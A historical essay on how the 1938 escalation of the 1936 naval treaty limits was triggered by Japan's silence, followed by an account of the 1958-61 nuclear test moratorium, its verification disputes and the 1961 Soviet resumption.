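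In the spring of 1937 the British naval attaché gave the Japanese navy minister a copy of Britain's naval estimates and asked, unsuccessfully, for Japan's in return. The Japanese promised to consider the request. In June Robert Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that they had not replied. The treaty was not yet in force, because Australia and Canada did not ratify it until 29 July.

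On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States sent Japan similar notes about persistent reports that it was building, or meant to build, capital ships and cruisers outside the limits. Without explicit assurances to the contrary, the notes said, these reports "must be deemed to be authentic", according to a chronology on ibiblio. The three governments were telling Japan in advance that they would treat silence as confirmation. The notes set a time limit, and a press report, Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, called the British note "virtually an ultimatum".

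Japan replied on 12 February. Two days later Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that it had refused the information and the assurances and had turned down talks on limiting tonnage and guns (Hansard, 1938). According to Papers Past's *Naval Building*, the Japanese government said it was ready for talks that put limits on numbers first. It thought it unfair to imply that Japan was violating a treaty it had not signed. It also argued, according to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, that withholding information did not show that a country was building beyond the limits.

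Japan might have answered through quieter channels. An American newspaper reported that the Japanese foreign ministry had hinted it might provide the information if someone asked unofficially, and that Washington ignored the hint. Then the Japanese ambassador in London went to the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked which assurances would make escalation unnecessary.

Officials tentatively told Herschel Johnson, the American chargé d'affaires in London, that Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not at present intend to build ships outside the limits. It would also have to supply its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and give warning of any change. The French also wanted Japan to promise not to build such ships for anyone else. In return, Japan could have similar information, and nobody would publish the figures. Johnson reported this on 1 March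 in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. The British were not hopeful, and thought it best to give notice at once and use the three months' wait for any further talks.

### The notices of 31 March

The allies then had to choose a legal basis for escalation. On 8 March Cordell Hull cabled that using Article 25 was open to serious objection, because there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outside power had authorized or built a ship beyond the limits. He believed instead that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. President Roosevelt marked his approval in the margin of the telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*.

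Hull's reasoning fitted the trigger of Article 26 well, but that article released a party only from its programme, and he wanted complete freedom over the size and guns of American battleships. He seems to have thought that the word "depart" could be read to cover the limits too, which Article 26 hardly allows. Later in March he gave way and accepted Article 25 if the others preferred it. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received. This wording would let them treat an unproven report as sufficient evidence of the ship that Article 25 required.

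The British and American governments gave notice on 31 March. Britain did not yet say how far it would exceed the limits, because that would depend on the consultations. Its stated reason was close to the one in Hull's draft. The American notice differed mainly in claiming freedom over guns as well as tonnage. Papers Past's *Naval Force*, which summarizes both notices, also reports that France would not invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. French officials had been unable to confirm the reports about Japan and worried more about what Germany and Italy would do once anyone built larger ships.

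According to the same reports, naval circles in Tokyo regretted the American decision and said that secrecy was indispensable to a country with a weaker navy. They said that if the others actually built beyond 35,000 tons, Japan would have to change its plans and build bigger ships too.

### Three months of consultation

Before the consultations began, Hull had told his embassy that the United States had no intention of setting a new limit, then or at any time during the life of the treaty. The first meeting took place at the Foreign Office on 12 April. Joseph Kennedy, the new American ambassador, described it in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*.

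The French wanted to keep the departure as narrow as possible and to announce the new limit soon. They feared that without one, continental navies would start building larger ships and the competition might spread to smaller classes. Admiral Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain also had the awkward task of telling Germany and the Soviet Union what it now planned. Neither had signed the 1936 treaty, but Britain had separate naval agreements with both that required this.

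On 3 May Hull agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons, with guns staying at 16 inches. When the British again pressed for a lower tonnage, he replied that the choice was 45,000 tons or complete freedom for everyone. He added that the United States had agreed to set a limit at all largely because of the British arguments.

The British had wanted a limit nearer 40,000 tons, partly because of the size of their dockyards. Chatfield pointed out that Britain's home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide, and that a 45,000-ton battleship that met British requirements would probably be wider.

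The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the three-month wait ended on 29 June. On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. Alfred Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that afternoon that the figure was higher than his government had wished. He said Britain did not intend "for the present" to build a capital ship of more than 40,000 tons and trusted that the other European naval powers would also stay within that limit. He added that Britain and Germany had signed a similar protocol that day, that the government still awaited a Soviet reply, and that the new limit would not affect the agreement holding the German fleet to 35% of the British one (Hansard).

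France stayed at 35,000 tons on condition that no European country except Britain went higher, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. The three parties thus had one legal limit of 45,000 tons and two lower voluntary limits. Even the United States did not rush to build to 45,000 tons. In August, newspapers reported that the navy had recommended ships of that size and that Roosevelt would probably consent if satisfied that Japan was exceeding the limits.

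### What Japan was building

Japanese diplomats had implied that their new battleships might reach 40,000 tons. The British and Americans guessed at least 43,000, according to Navy General Board. The figure in most press rumours was 46,000.

The real ship was the *Yamato*, which carried nine 18.1-inch guns and is usually listed at about 64,000 tons standard displacement. Navy General Board gives more than 69,000, but that is probably the ship's weight on trials, with fuel on board. Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel at Kure in November 1937, three months before the notes asking about the ship. It laid the keel of a sister ship, the *Musashi*, at Nagasaki on 29 March 1938, two days before Britain and the United States gave notice. Japan had already decided to build bigger ships when naval circles in Tokyo said that escalation might force it to.

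Japan worked hard to hide both ships. According to the usual accounts, the navy fenced and partly roofed the dock at Kure, and the Nagasaki yard hung a huge curtain of palm-fibre rope around the slipway. The navy's own papers described the guns as 40-centimetre, or just under 16 inches. By March 1939 newspapers were reporting 15-mile restricted zones around Japanese shipyards and repeating rumours of 18-inch guns, which a report in Papers Past said nobody could verify.

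American intelligence apparently credited the ships with 16-inch guns for much of the Pacific war, and the Allies seem to have established the true figures only after Japan surrendered in 1945, when they could question its designers. Yet the British had picked up a correct clue about the guns' calibre in 1936. The powers also rightly suspected Japan, but they still set their new limits well below the ships they were responding to.

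### Silence as a trigger

A refusal to answer should have raised the asking powers' estimate of the chance of a breach, but not to certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before asking they put that chance at 20%. A power in breach would refuse to answer 90% of the time, and a power not in breach might still refuse 30% of the time, out of pride or habitual secrecy. In 100 such cases, 18 of the 20 powers in breach would refuse, as would 24 of the 80 not in breach. The chance of a breach after a refusal is therefore 18 out of 42, or about 43%.

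A refusal therefore more than doubles the estimated chance of a breach but leaves it below 50%. The result depends heavily on how often an innocent power would refuse. Japan's navy minister had said in December 1936 that the navy meant to preserve its building secrets, and Japan rejected any limits on quality without limits on numbers. If an innocent Japan would have refused 80% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance of a breach only from 20% to 22%. The Japanese reply argued more or less the same point, that refusing was not good evidence of a breach.

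The ultimatum, however, gave an innocent power a reason to answer if it valued its rivals' restraint, since silence would release them from the limit. If only 10% of innocent powers would then refuse, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a breach to 69%. But Japan had just rejected the system and may not have cared much whether others stayed within 35,000 tons.

The three governments also had intelligence reports. If these had already raised the chance of a breach to 50%, a refusal under the original assumptions would take it to 75%. A government could reasonably act on a lower chance. If being unprepared for a real breach would be twice as bad as responding to an imaginary one, it should act once the chance passes one in three. But Article 25 required an actual ship outside the limits, so the notices had to present a probability as a fact. France, which had seen no proof, declined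 to join them.

Relying on a refusal had advantages. Anyone could see that Japan had refused, so Britain did not have to reveal its sources or prove what was happening inside a closed yard. Nor could an outside power block the clause merely by hiding its ships well. But a refusal gave little indication of the size of a breach. Hull used the uncertainty to argue for no limit at all, and the powers settled on 45,000 tons because that was the lowest figure the United States would accept.

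The greater weakness is that a country can escape the trigger by lying. Germany laid down the *Bismarck* in 1936 and declared it at 35,000 tons, when it was nearly 42,000. Like Japan, Germany was not a party to the 1936 treaty, so the ship would have met the test of Article 25. But Germany had answered Britain's questions, and in the example above, an answer lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to about 3%. Britain escalated in response to Japan's refusal to reply, and on 30 June it signed a protocol with Germany despite the false figure Germany had given.

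### Did the smaller agreement survive?

On one reading, the escalator clause worked in 1938. The limits on carriers, cruisers and submarines stayed in place despite rumours that Japan was building cruisers of up to 18,000 tons, as did the 16-inch gun limit and the exchange of building programmes. The consultations moved the United States from no limit to a definite one, and gave Britain and France time to announce lower ceilings of their own. Without the clause, a government could only have stayed in the treaty or left it, and might well have left.

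On the other reading, the protocol only recorded that restraint had failed. The American navy wanted larger ships for its own reasons. It worried that its latest 35,000-ton design was too slow, and by early 1938 it had sketches of faster battleships starting at just over 49,000 tons. The new limit forced it to trim those designs but still allowed the large, fast *Iowa* class. Britain gave up little by promising to stay within 40,000 tons, since its docks could not easily take anything bigger. Two British ships of about 40,500 tons, slightly over the promised figure, followed in 1939. The most important powers outside the treaty were already well past the old limit, and Japan was past the new one.

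The first reading is more accurate about what happened among the parties. The change in the American position between March and May is good evidence for it, because Hull had not wanted a limit and credited the British with persuading him. But the agreement that survived was among friendly powers that were not arming against each other. It saved them money and spared them surprises, but did nothing to restrain Japan or Germany. It was also tested only briefly. In April 1939 Hitler renounced the naval agreement with Britain, and in September Britain and France went to war, which entitled them to suspend the whole treaty under Article 24. Neither of the two British battleships was finished.

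## How the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was made

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on the basis of separate public statements, rather than signed treaties like those between the naval powers. Each side had rejected the other's terms, but the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

### Fallout and the balance of advantage

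Testing became a political issue mainly because of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the air or near the ground scatter downwind. In 1954 the American "Bravo" test in the Pacific, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died, and Burr and Montford (2003) are certain that radiation played a part. Their *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American weapons, denied that the tests did any harm, although its own studies had raised doubts about the safety of strontium-90 in food. In January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists and scholars from 44 countries petitioned the United Nations for a halt to testing.

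President Eisenhower cared about this opinion. In 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought accepting a moratorium might put pressure on the Russians. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and for years he would not overrule them.

Eisenhower's officials could not agree on whether a halt would help the United States militarily. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, cites a March 1958 memorandum in which the Pentagon estimated that American weapons gave more explosive power for their weight than Soviet ones, and that the gap would narrow if both sides kept testing. A halt could therefore have helped preserve the American lead, but it would also have ended some American programmes, so the Pentagon opposed one unless it came with agreed inspection and wider arms control.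 In August Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, still thought a halt would be militarily harmful, while James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would favour whichever side was ahead. Eisenhower chose a halt largely for political reasons.

McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed a halt first. The timing partly explains this. The Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. If the Americans cancelled their tests, the Soviet Union would gain several months. If they went ahead, they would look like the obstacle to peace, and the Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it was ready.

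### The Soviet declaration and the American offer

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, decreed a unilateral end to Soviet tests and called on the other two nuclear powers to follow. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958), the Soviet leader, told China's premier that his government would no longer consider itself bound if the other nuclear powers went on testing. The decree set no deadline for their reply and did not say how many foreign tests would release the Soviet Union. Khrushchev also urged haste because only three countries had the bomb, and agreement would become harder once others did. China had decided to build one a few years earlier.

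According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958), the American government immediately objected that the announcement offered no assurance against cheating. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had promised in "bold headlines" to stop testing and added in "small type" that it might start again if the United States carried out a long-announced test series. The United States went ahead with the series, firing thirty-five shots in the Pacific between April and August. Eisenhower had told the Atomic Energy Commission to expand it because he was already thinking of a pause in testing.

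Eisenhower made his own offer on 22 August, the day after scientists from both blocs finished a study of how to detect tests. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (Eisenhower, 1958) proposed that talks begin on 31 October on an agreement to suspend tests under an international control system. If the other nuclear powers accepted this in principle, the United States would withhold its tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". An earlier version, the State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement*, would also have released the United States from this pledge if Britain tested, but the final text omitted that condition.

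The offer also mentioned year-by-year extensions if an agreed inspection system was installed and working and the parties were making satisfactory progress on larger arms control measures. These conditions belonged to the agreement that the negotiators had yet to write. For the first year, the United States asked only that the Soviet Union not test, so the American halt began without inspection.

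### The rush to finish

Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but rejected the one-year suspension of tests. *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958) conveyed to the United Nations his answers to a *Pravda* correspondent. He called the suspension meaningless because preparing the next test series took exactly a year. He thought the link to wider disarmament was a reliable way to prevent any agreement, and he wanted the talks to produce a permanent ban within two or three weeks. He also announced that Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its March undertaking. The Americans had set off more than thirty explosions since April, and Britain had begun a new series the same day it declared itself ready to negotiate.

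Both sides then tested as fast as they could. The Americans fired nineteen weapon shots in Nevada, along with some small safety experiments, and finished on 30 October. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, and McDonnell counts seventeen Soviet tests before the talks opened. *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (Sobolev, 1958) contains a statement in which the Soviet government "emphatically rejects" the one-year suspension. The government claimed the right to match, one for one, every American and British explosion since 31 March, unless the Western powers signed a permanent ban. By its count, the Americans alone had fired about fifty.

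The United States and Britain stopped testing as the talks began. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, which triggered the one condition in the American offer. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, Eisenhower declared that these tests relieved the United States "from any obligation", but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being" and reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop shortly. He had told Dulles, his secretary of state, that the recent rush had involved more testing than thinking. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test of 1958, far short of the number it had claimed.

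There was no moratorium agreement for the two Soviet tests of November 1958 to breach, although McDonnell calls them technical breaches of one. According to the foreword of Ogle's official American history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), Khrushchev had agreed to the date of the talks "but not to a moratorium". The Soviet Union stopped testing after 3 November, but it seems to have made no promise to refrain until August 1959, when it said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not. The November tests were supposed to end the American promise, which survived only because Eisenhower chose not to use his release.

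These pledges had almost no exit terms. The 1936 naval treaty had required a party to give its reasons, consult the others and wait three months before departing from its limits. In 1958 a party could resume testing without notice, and a single small test would have freed its rivals from their pledges entirely. A state that learned of one possible nuclear test could only ignore it or end the halt.

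### What the Geneva experts promised

Each side could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere, because the explosions spread radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far away and produced pressure waves in the air and radio pulses. The Americans learned of the two November shots this way within days. A deep underground explosion usually traps its debris, so distant observers have only its seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake.

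Experts from eight countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a network of about 170 control posts on land. In Burr and Montford's summary, the network would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The 90% figure actually referred to earthquakes. The experts expected the posts to identify about nine in ten earthquakes of that strength as natural, and someone would have to investigate the rest.

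The method distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some instruments first record a push and others a pull. But the first movement is small, and background vibration can hide it when the signal is weak. Seismographs can therefore detect some explosions that the method cannot identify.

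The experts did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide that an event was suspicious enough to send an inspection team. Khrushchev nonetheless accepted all their conclusions within days, and said they disproved the "myth" that nobody could monitor a ban. Eisenhower also treated the report as proof that supervision was technically possible. Both governments had committed themselves to a system based on very little data, since the United States had fired its first fully contained underground test only the year before.

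### The revised threshold and the big hole

The last Nevada series included shots meant to improve those data. Based on the results, Killian told Eisenhower in January 1959 that the threshold was about 20 kilotons rather than 5. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, would have fallen below it. Eisenhower concluded that he would need either far more stations or a treaty that left out the smaller underground tests. By February Douglas Dillon of the State Department was saying that the government might never have entered the negotiations if it had known this the previous summer. He added that the American aim had shifted towards avoiding blame for the failure of the talks.

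Soviet negotiators had accepted the experts' report in full, but the Americans now disowned part of it. When scientists from the two sides met in late 1959 to discuss the new data, the Soviet team disputed or ignored any evidence that more inspection was needed, apparently on instructions. Burr and Montford write that the new American figures were wrong and overstated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The Soviet scientists therefore had a better case than the Americans supposed, though they seem to have made it for political reasons.

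Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a harder objection, based on what became known as decoupling. A bomb that goes off in a tight hole crushes and cracks the surrounding rock, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb instead hangs in the middle of a very large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure on them may then be low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that the signal might shrink by a factor of about 300, in which case a 20-kiloton test would look like one of less than 70 tons.

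The theory of decoupling was sound, though it overestimated how much a cavity would weaken the seismic signal. In 1966 the United States fired a 380-ton nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. By later estimates, hiding one kiloton in deep salt takes a cavity about 25 metres in radius, or some 65,000 cubic metres, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. A 20-kiloton test would need about 1.3 million cubic metres, around half the volume of the Great Pyramid of Giza, and a country hiding such a test would have to remove all that salt without attracting notice. Decoupling was therefore a plausible way to hide a very small test but a poor way to hide a large one. Its importance during the moratorium was political, because no network of seismographs could rule it out, and opponents of a ban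 could always describe a test that the network would miss.

### Three inspections or twenty

If instruments could not identify every event, inspectors would have to examine some of them on the ground. The Soviet Union had accepted this in principle in 1957, according to a chronology in TIME, but would not say how many inspections it would allow. At Geneva it first insisted on what amounted to a veto over each inspection. In April 1959 Khrushchev offered a yearly quota instead, and in August 1960 his negotiators proposed three inspections a year, compared with an American figure of 20.

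Burr and Montford explain that the Americans chose a quota of 20 inspections a year because they wanted to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a 20% chance of being inspected under the American quota and a 3% chance under the Soviet one. A state that hid five tests in a year would have at least one of them inspected about two times in three under the American quota and about one time in seven under the Soviet one.

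Inspectors would go to the most suspicious events, so they would do better than if they chose at random. But a team that reached the right area might still fail to find a hole in the ground. The odds of detection needed to deter cheating depended on what a cheat would lose if caught. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, would accept an imperfect system that deterred cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty, wanted an ironclad one.

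Eisenhower also hoped that inspection would help open up Soviet society. Khrushchev feared this, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". He believed each extra inspection would give away military information even if the Soviets obeyed a ban, so his resistance was poor evidence that he planned to cheat.

The negotiators came closest to getting around this problem in early 1960. In February Eisenhower proposed to ban all tests except underground ones that would register below magnitude 4.75. This replaced the disputed threshold in kilotons with one that seismographs could measure directly. In March Khrushchev accepted the outline if the parties also stopped the smaller tests, without verification, for four or five years. Eisenhower agreed to two years. The leaders planned to settle the length of this pause and the number of inspections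 at a summit in Paris in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

### What counted as a test

The American pledge covered "testing of atomic and hydrogen weapons" but defined neither testing nor weapons. Some of the vagueness was deliberate. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, Dulles noted that a draft's wording would permit explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging harbours, and that the Soviet decree was substantially identical on this point. The United States planned such explosions during the halt but carried out none.

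Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, state that when the moratorium began nobody discussed experiments too small for outsiders to notice, and that the government had no policy on them. A safety problem soon made a policy necessary. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which squeezes its uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Designers wanted weapons to be "one-point safe", meaning that a fire or crash that set off the explosive at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists reported that the safety of some designs seemed to depend on exactly where the explosive was set off. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958.

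In August Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments to estimate what a weapon would do in an accident. Scientists would set off the explosive of a real weapon design, but with far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. They would add a little more with each firing until they detected the start of a chain reaction, then use the results to estimate how the full weapon would behave.

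Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, insisted that the president understand what he was approving, so that laboratory staff could be confident the work was honest. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan to Eisenhower, with a yield limit equivalent to one pound of high explosive. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" on weapons, but did not say what these involved. Two days later Bradbury was told that the president had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

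The first hydronuclear experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos did 35, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. In most of them, the chain reaction released no more energy than a thousandth or a hundredth of a pound of TNT. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound. The Geneva experts had hoped to police a limit of five kilotons, which is more than 25 million times as much.

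Thorn and Westervelt argue that these experiments were not nuclear explosions, because the chain reaction released far less energy than the chemical explosive around it. This definition is reasonable, though they concede that no official one existed. They add that the experiments could contribute almost nothing to new designs of the kind then entering service, and that they led to a safer version of one weapon. After a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in one of its bombs went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the safety change had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear explosion more than a thousandfold.

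McDonnell thinks that the experiments at least violated the spirit of the moratorium, and he cites doubts about their purpose, since some may have served research on decoupling. Safety is a much more likely motive given the detailed Los Alamos account, though that account comes from a laboratory that wanted to show how dangerous a test ban could be. The strongest argument against the experiments is their secrecy. Washington drafted a contingency announcement but did not issue it, and the public learned of the programme only from a 1976 memoir by George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor. The Soviet Union therefore never had a chance to object or to claim the same exemption. Because Eisenhower had made the promise alone, he could decide alone what it meant. A signed agreement would have had to define a test, which proved difficult. In the late 1970s American officials argued at length over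 which tiny experiments a comprehensive ban should permit, and settled on a limit of 100 pounds.

### Suspicion and compliance

American officials worried mainly about hidden Soviet tests. In October 1959 Dillon warned against sliding into a halt without controls. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because it would have thought the political damage from exposure too great. That reasoning could not reassure anyone who thought the chance of exposure negligible. A month later Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the military case for testing rested mainly on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests, rather than on anything the United States would gain from its own.

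Soviet leaders said they had no such fear, claiming in an October 1958 statement that no nuclear explosion anywhere went undetected. They suspected that the West would use a pause to prepare its next series of tests, as Khrushchev had said in August. In fact the United States took apart much of its testing organization, and within a year many of the test specialists at Los Alamos had moved to other work.

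Historians have found no nuclear weapon test by any of the three powers from 3 November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Neither the official list of Soviet tests, which Russia published in 1996, nor the American list shows any. The Russian list leaves out hydronuclear experiments, which Soviet scientists also conducted during the Cold War, so it does not show whether Moscow, like Eisenhower, thought its promise allowed them.

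## Why the test moratorium collapsed in 1961

The American promise not to test expired long before the halt in testing ended. In August 1959, with the Geneva talks in recess, the United States extended its one-year suspension by two months, to 31 December, and Britain followed. Two days after the American announcement, the Soviet Union said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. On 29 December, with no treaty in sight, President Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the American suspension would lapse at the end of the year. The United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance.

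| Date | Party | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 1958 | United States | No tests for a year from the start of talks | A Soviet test |
| 26 August 1959 | United States | No tests until 31 December 1959 | The date |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | No tests | A Western test |
| 29 December 1959 | United States | Notice before any test | Nothing stated |

From January 1960, the Soviet Union was still bound by a conditional promise not to test, while the United States had promised only to give warning before resuming tests, which it could do for any reason. But an American test would release the Soviet Union from its promise. As Time had pointed out in 1959, the Soviet pledge left Washington to choose between letting the halt continue and taking the propaganda loss of testing first. Both governments continued to refrain from testing, without an end date or agreed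 terms, largely because neither wanted to be blamed for starting again.

Many Americans wanted to test anyway. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television in the autumn of 1959 that the country must not fall behind and might test underground. According to Time, there had been almost no public debate on the halt until then. The day after Eisenhower's statement, officials were already drafting answers to questions about the country's readiness to resume. In March 1960, however, Senator John F. Kennedy, then running for president, privately promised Eisenhower that he would honour any halt extending into the next term. Two days after Kennedy won the election, Robert Wilson of the Atomic Energy Commission called in a speech for early underground tests. Burr and Montford, in their overview for the National Security Archive (2003), describe similar pressure on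 Khrushchev from the Soviet military.

### The French tests

France exploded its first nuclear bomb, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and tested three more there by the end of April 1961. All four tests were in the atmosphere. France took no part in the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing.

It was unclear whether a French test released the Soviet Union from its pledge not to test. McDonnell writes that the pledge held as long as the United States and Britain refrained, while Time understood it to hold until any other country tested. The phrase "Western powers" could include France, a member of NATO. If it did, the Soviet Union had been free to test since France's first test in February 1960.

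The Soviet Union was free to resume testing after the first French test, but it waited eighteen months. Five weeks after that test, Khrushchev accepted the outline of Eisenhower's proposal for a partial ban and offered a pause on underground tests too small to verify. The Soviet Union also condemned the French tests and sided with Africans campaigning against them. When it resumed its own tests, Lawrence Borha, a Nigerian trade union leader, asked in Time what had become of that solidarity.

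Khrushchev brought up France when he defended his decision to resume testing in a conversation with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 7 September 1961. According to the Soviet record, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he complained that France had gone on testing while world opinion "remained calm". He had also heard that West Germany was taking part. He claimed a moral right to catch up because the Soviet Union had tested less than the Western powers. The official lists show 83 Soviet tests by the end of 1958, compared with nearly 200 American and 21 British ones. The four French explosions hardly affected that comparison, and they seem to have given Khrushchev an argument for testing more than a military reason.

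### The talks stall

The U-2 affair of May 1960 wrecked the Paris summit and ended plans for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. The Geneva talks continued, but the remaining questions needed decisions by national leaders, and Eisenhower had only months left in office.

Kennedy renewed the effort to negotiate a test ban, appointing John McCloy as his disarmament adviser within a week of taking office. But when the talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet Union now demanded that three administrators, one Western, one communist and one neutral, run the control system by unanimous agreement. This would have restored the veto over inspections that the Soviets had given up in 1959.

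When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in early June, Khrushchev insisted on no more than three inspections a year. After returning, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the negotiations so that the Soviets would seem responsible. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, suggested offering a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, so that the Soviet Union would be blamed if it refused and then tested. He also suggested that, if the United States resumed testing, it should neither admit nor deny its tests, even if they were generally known. That would have been hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's promise of notice, the only promise about testing that still bound the United States. On 28 July Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended that the United States begin preparing to test.

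By then the Soviet Union had been preparing for more than two weeks.

### The Soviet decision

On 21 June 1961 Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he summoned the country's leading weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume that autumn. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that further tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev angrily replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and that scientists should leave politics to the politicians (Alex Wellerstein, *An unearthly spectacle*, 2021).

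According to an editor's comment, based on Sakharov's memoirs, in a 1994 bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, Sakharov also warned Khrushchev in a note that resuming tests would "seriously jeopardize the test ban negotiations, the cause of disarmament, and world peace". Sakharov did not complain of American cheating, and neither did Khrushchev in his recorded reply. After Khrushchev refused, Sakharov worked on the new test series and tried to get as much as possible out of it.

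Wellerstein thinks the main cause was the Berlin crisis. West Berlin was a Western-held enclave deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty that would give East Germany control of access to it. He judged Kennedy weak and wanted to look tough. Two days before the Kremlin meeting, he had announced that he was suspending planned cuts in the Soviet army. On 13 August, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall.

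Khrushchev also had a military reason to resume testing. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons, some of them based near the Soviet border, while the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any missiles that could reach America. Better warheads would not fix the shortage of missiles immediately, but they would make each missile more effective. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said that scientists and the military had pressed him to test. Some probably had, but Sakharov, one of the most important scientists, advised against it.

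The explanations Khrushchev gave at the time do not fit the dates well. He told Nehru that the United States had responded to his German proposals by mobilizing, but Kennedy did not announce his military build-up until 25 July, two weeks after the Kremlin meeting. In its official announcement on 30 August, the Soviet government claimed that the Americans were about to test underground. American officials were moving toward testing, but McNamara did not recommend preparations until 28 July. At most, these events could have strengthened a decision that Khrushchev had already made.

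### Fifty-nine explosions in nine weeks

The Soviet news agency TASS announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. The first test followed on 1 September, the day leaders of the non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade. The official Russian list shows 59 explosions by 4 November, nearly one a day, almost all in the atmosphere. Yields through mid-October ranged from less than a kiloton to 12.5 megatons.

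On 30 October, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. The bomb, dropped from a plane, released about 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT), roughly a tenth of the combined yield of all nuclear tests ever conducted. In September, Khrushchev had told Nehru that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. He announced the higher figure on 17 October and went ahead with the test three days after the United Nations General Assembly appealed to him to cancel it.

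The designers had intended the bomb to yield 100 megatons, but Sakharov had them replace the uranium in its last stage with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. In 1958 he had estimated that even a "clean" bomb would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over 8,000 years, because it would produce radioactive carbon in the air. On that estimate, the test would eventually kill about 330,000 people. He hoped that a test this large would allow the series to be the last in the atmosphere.

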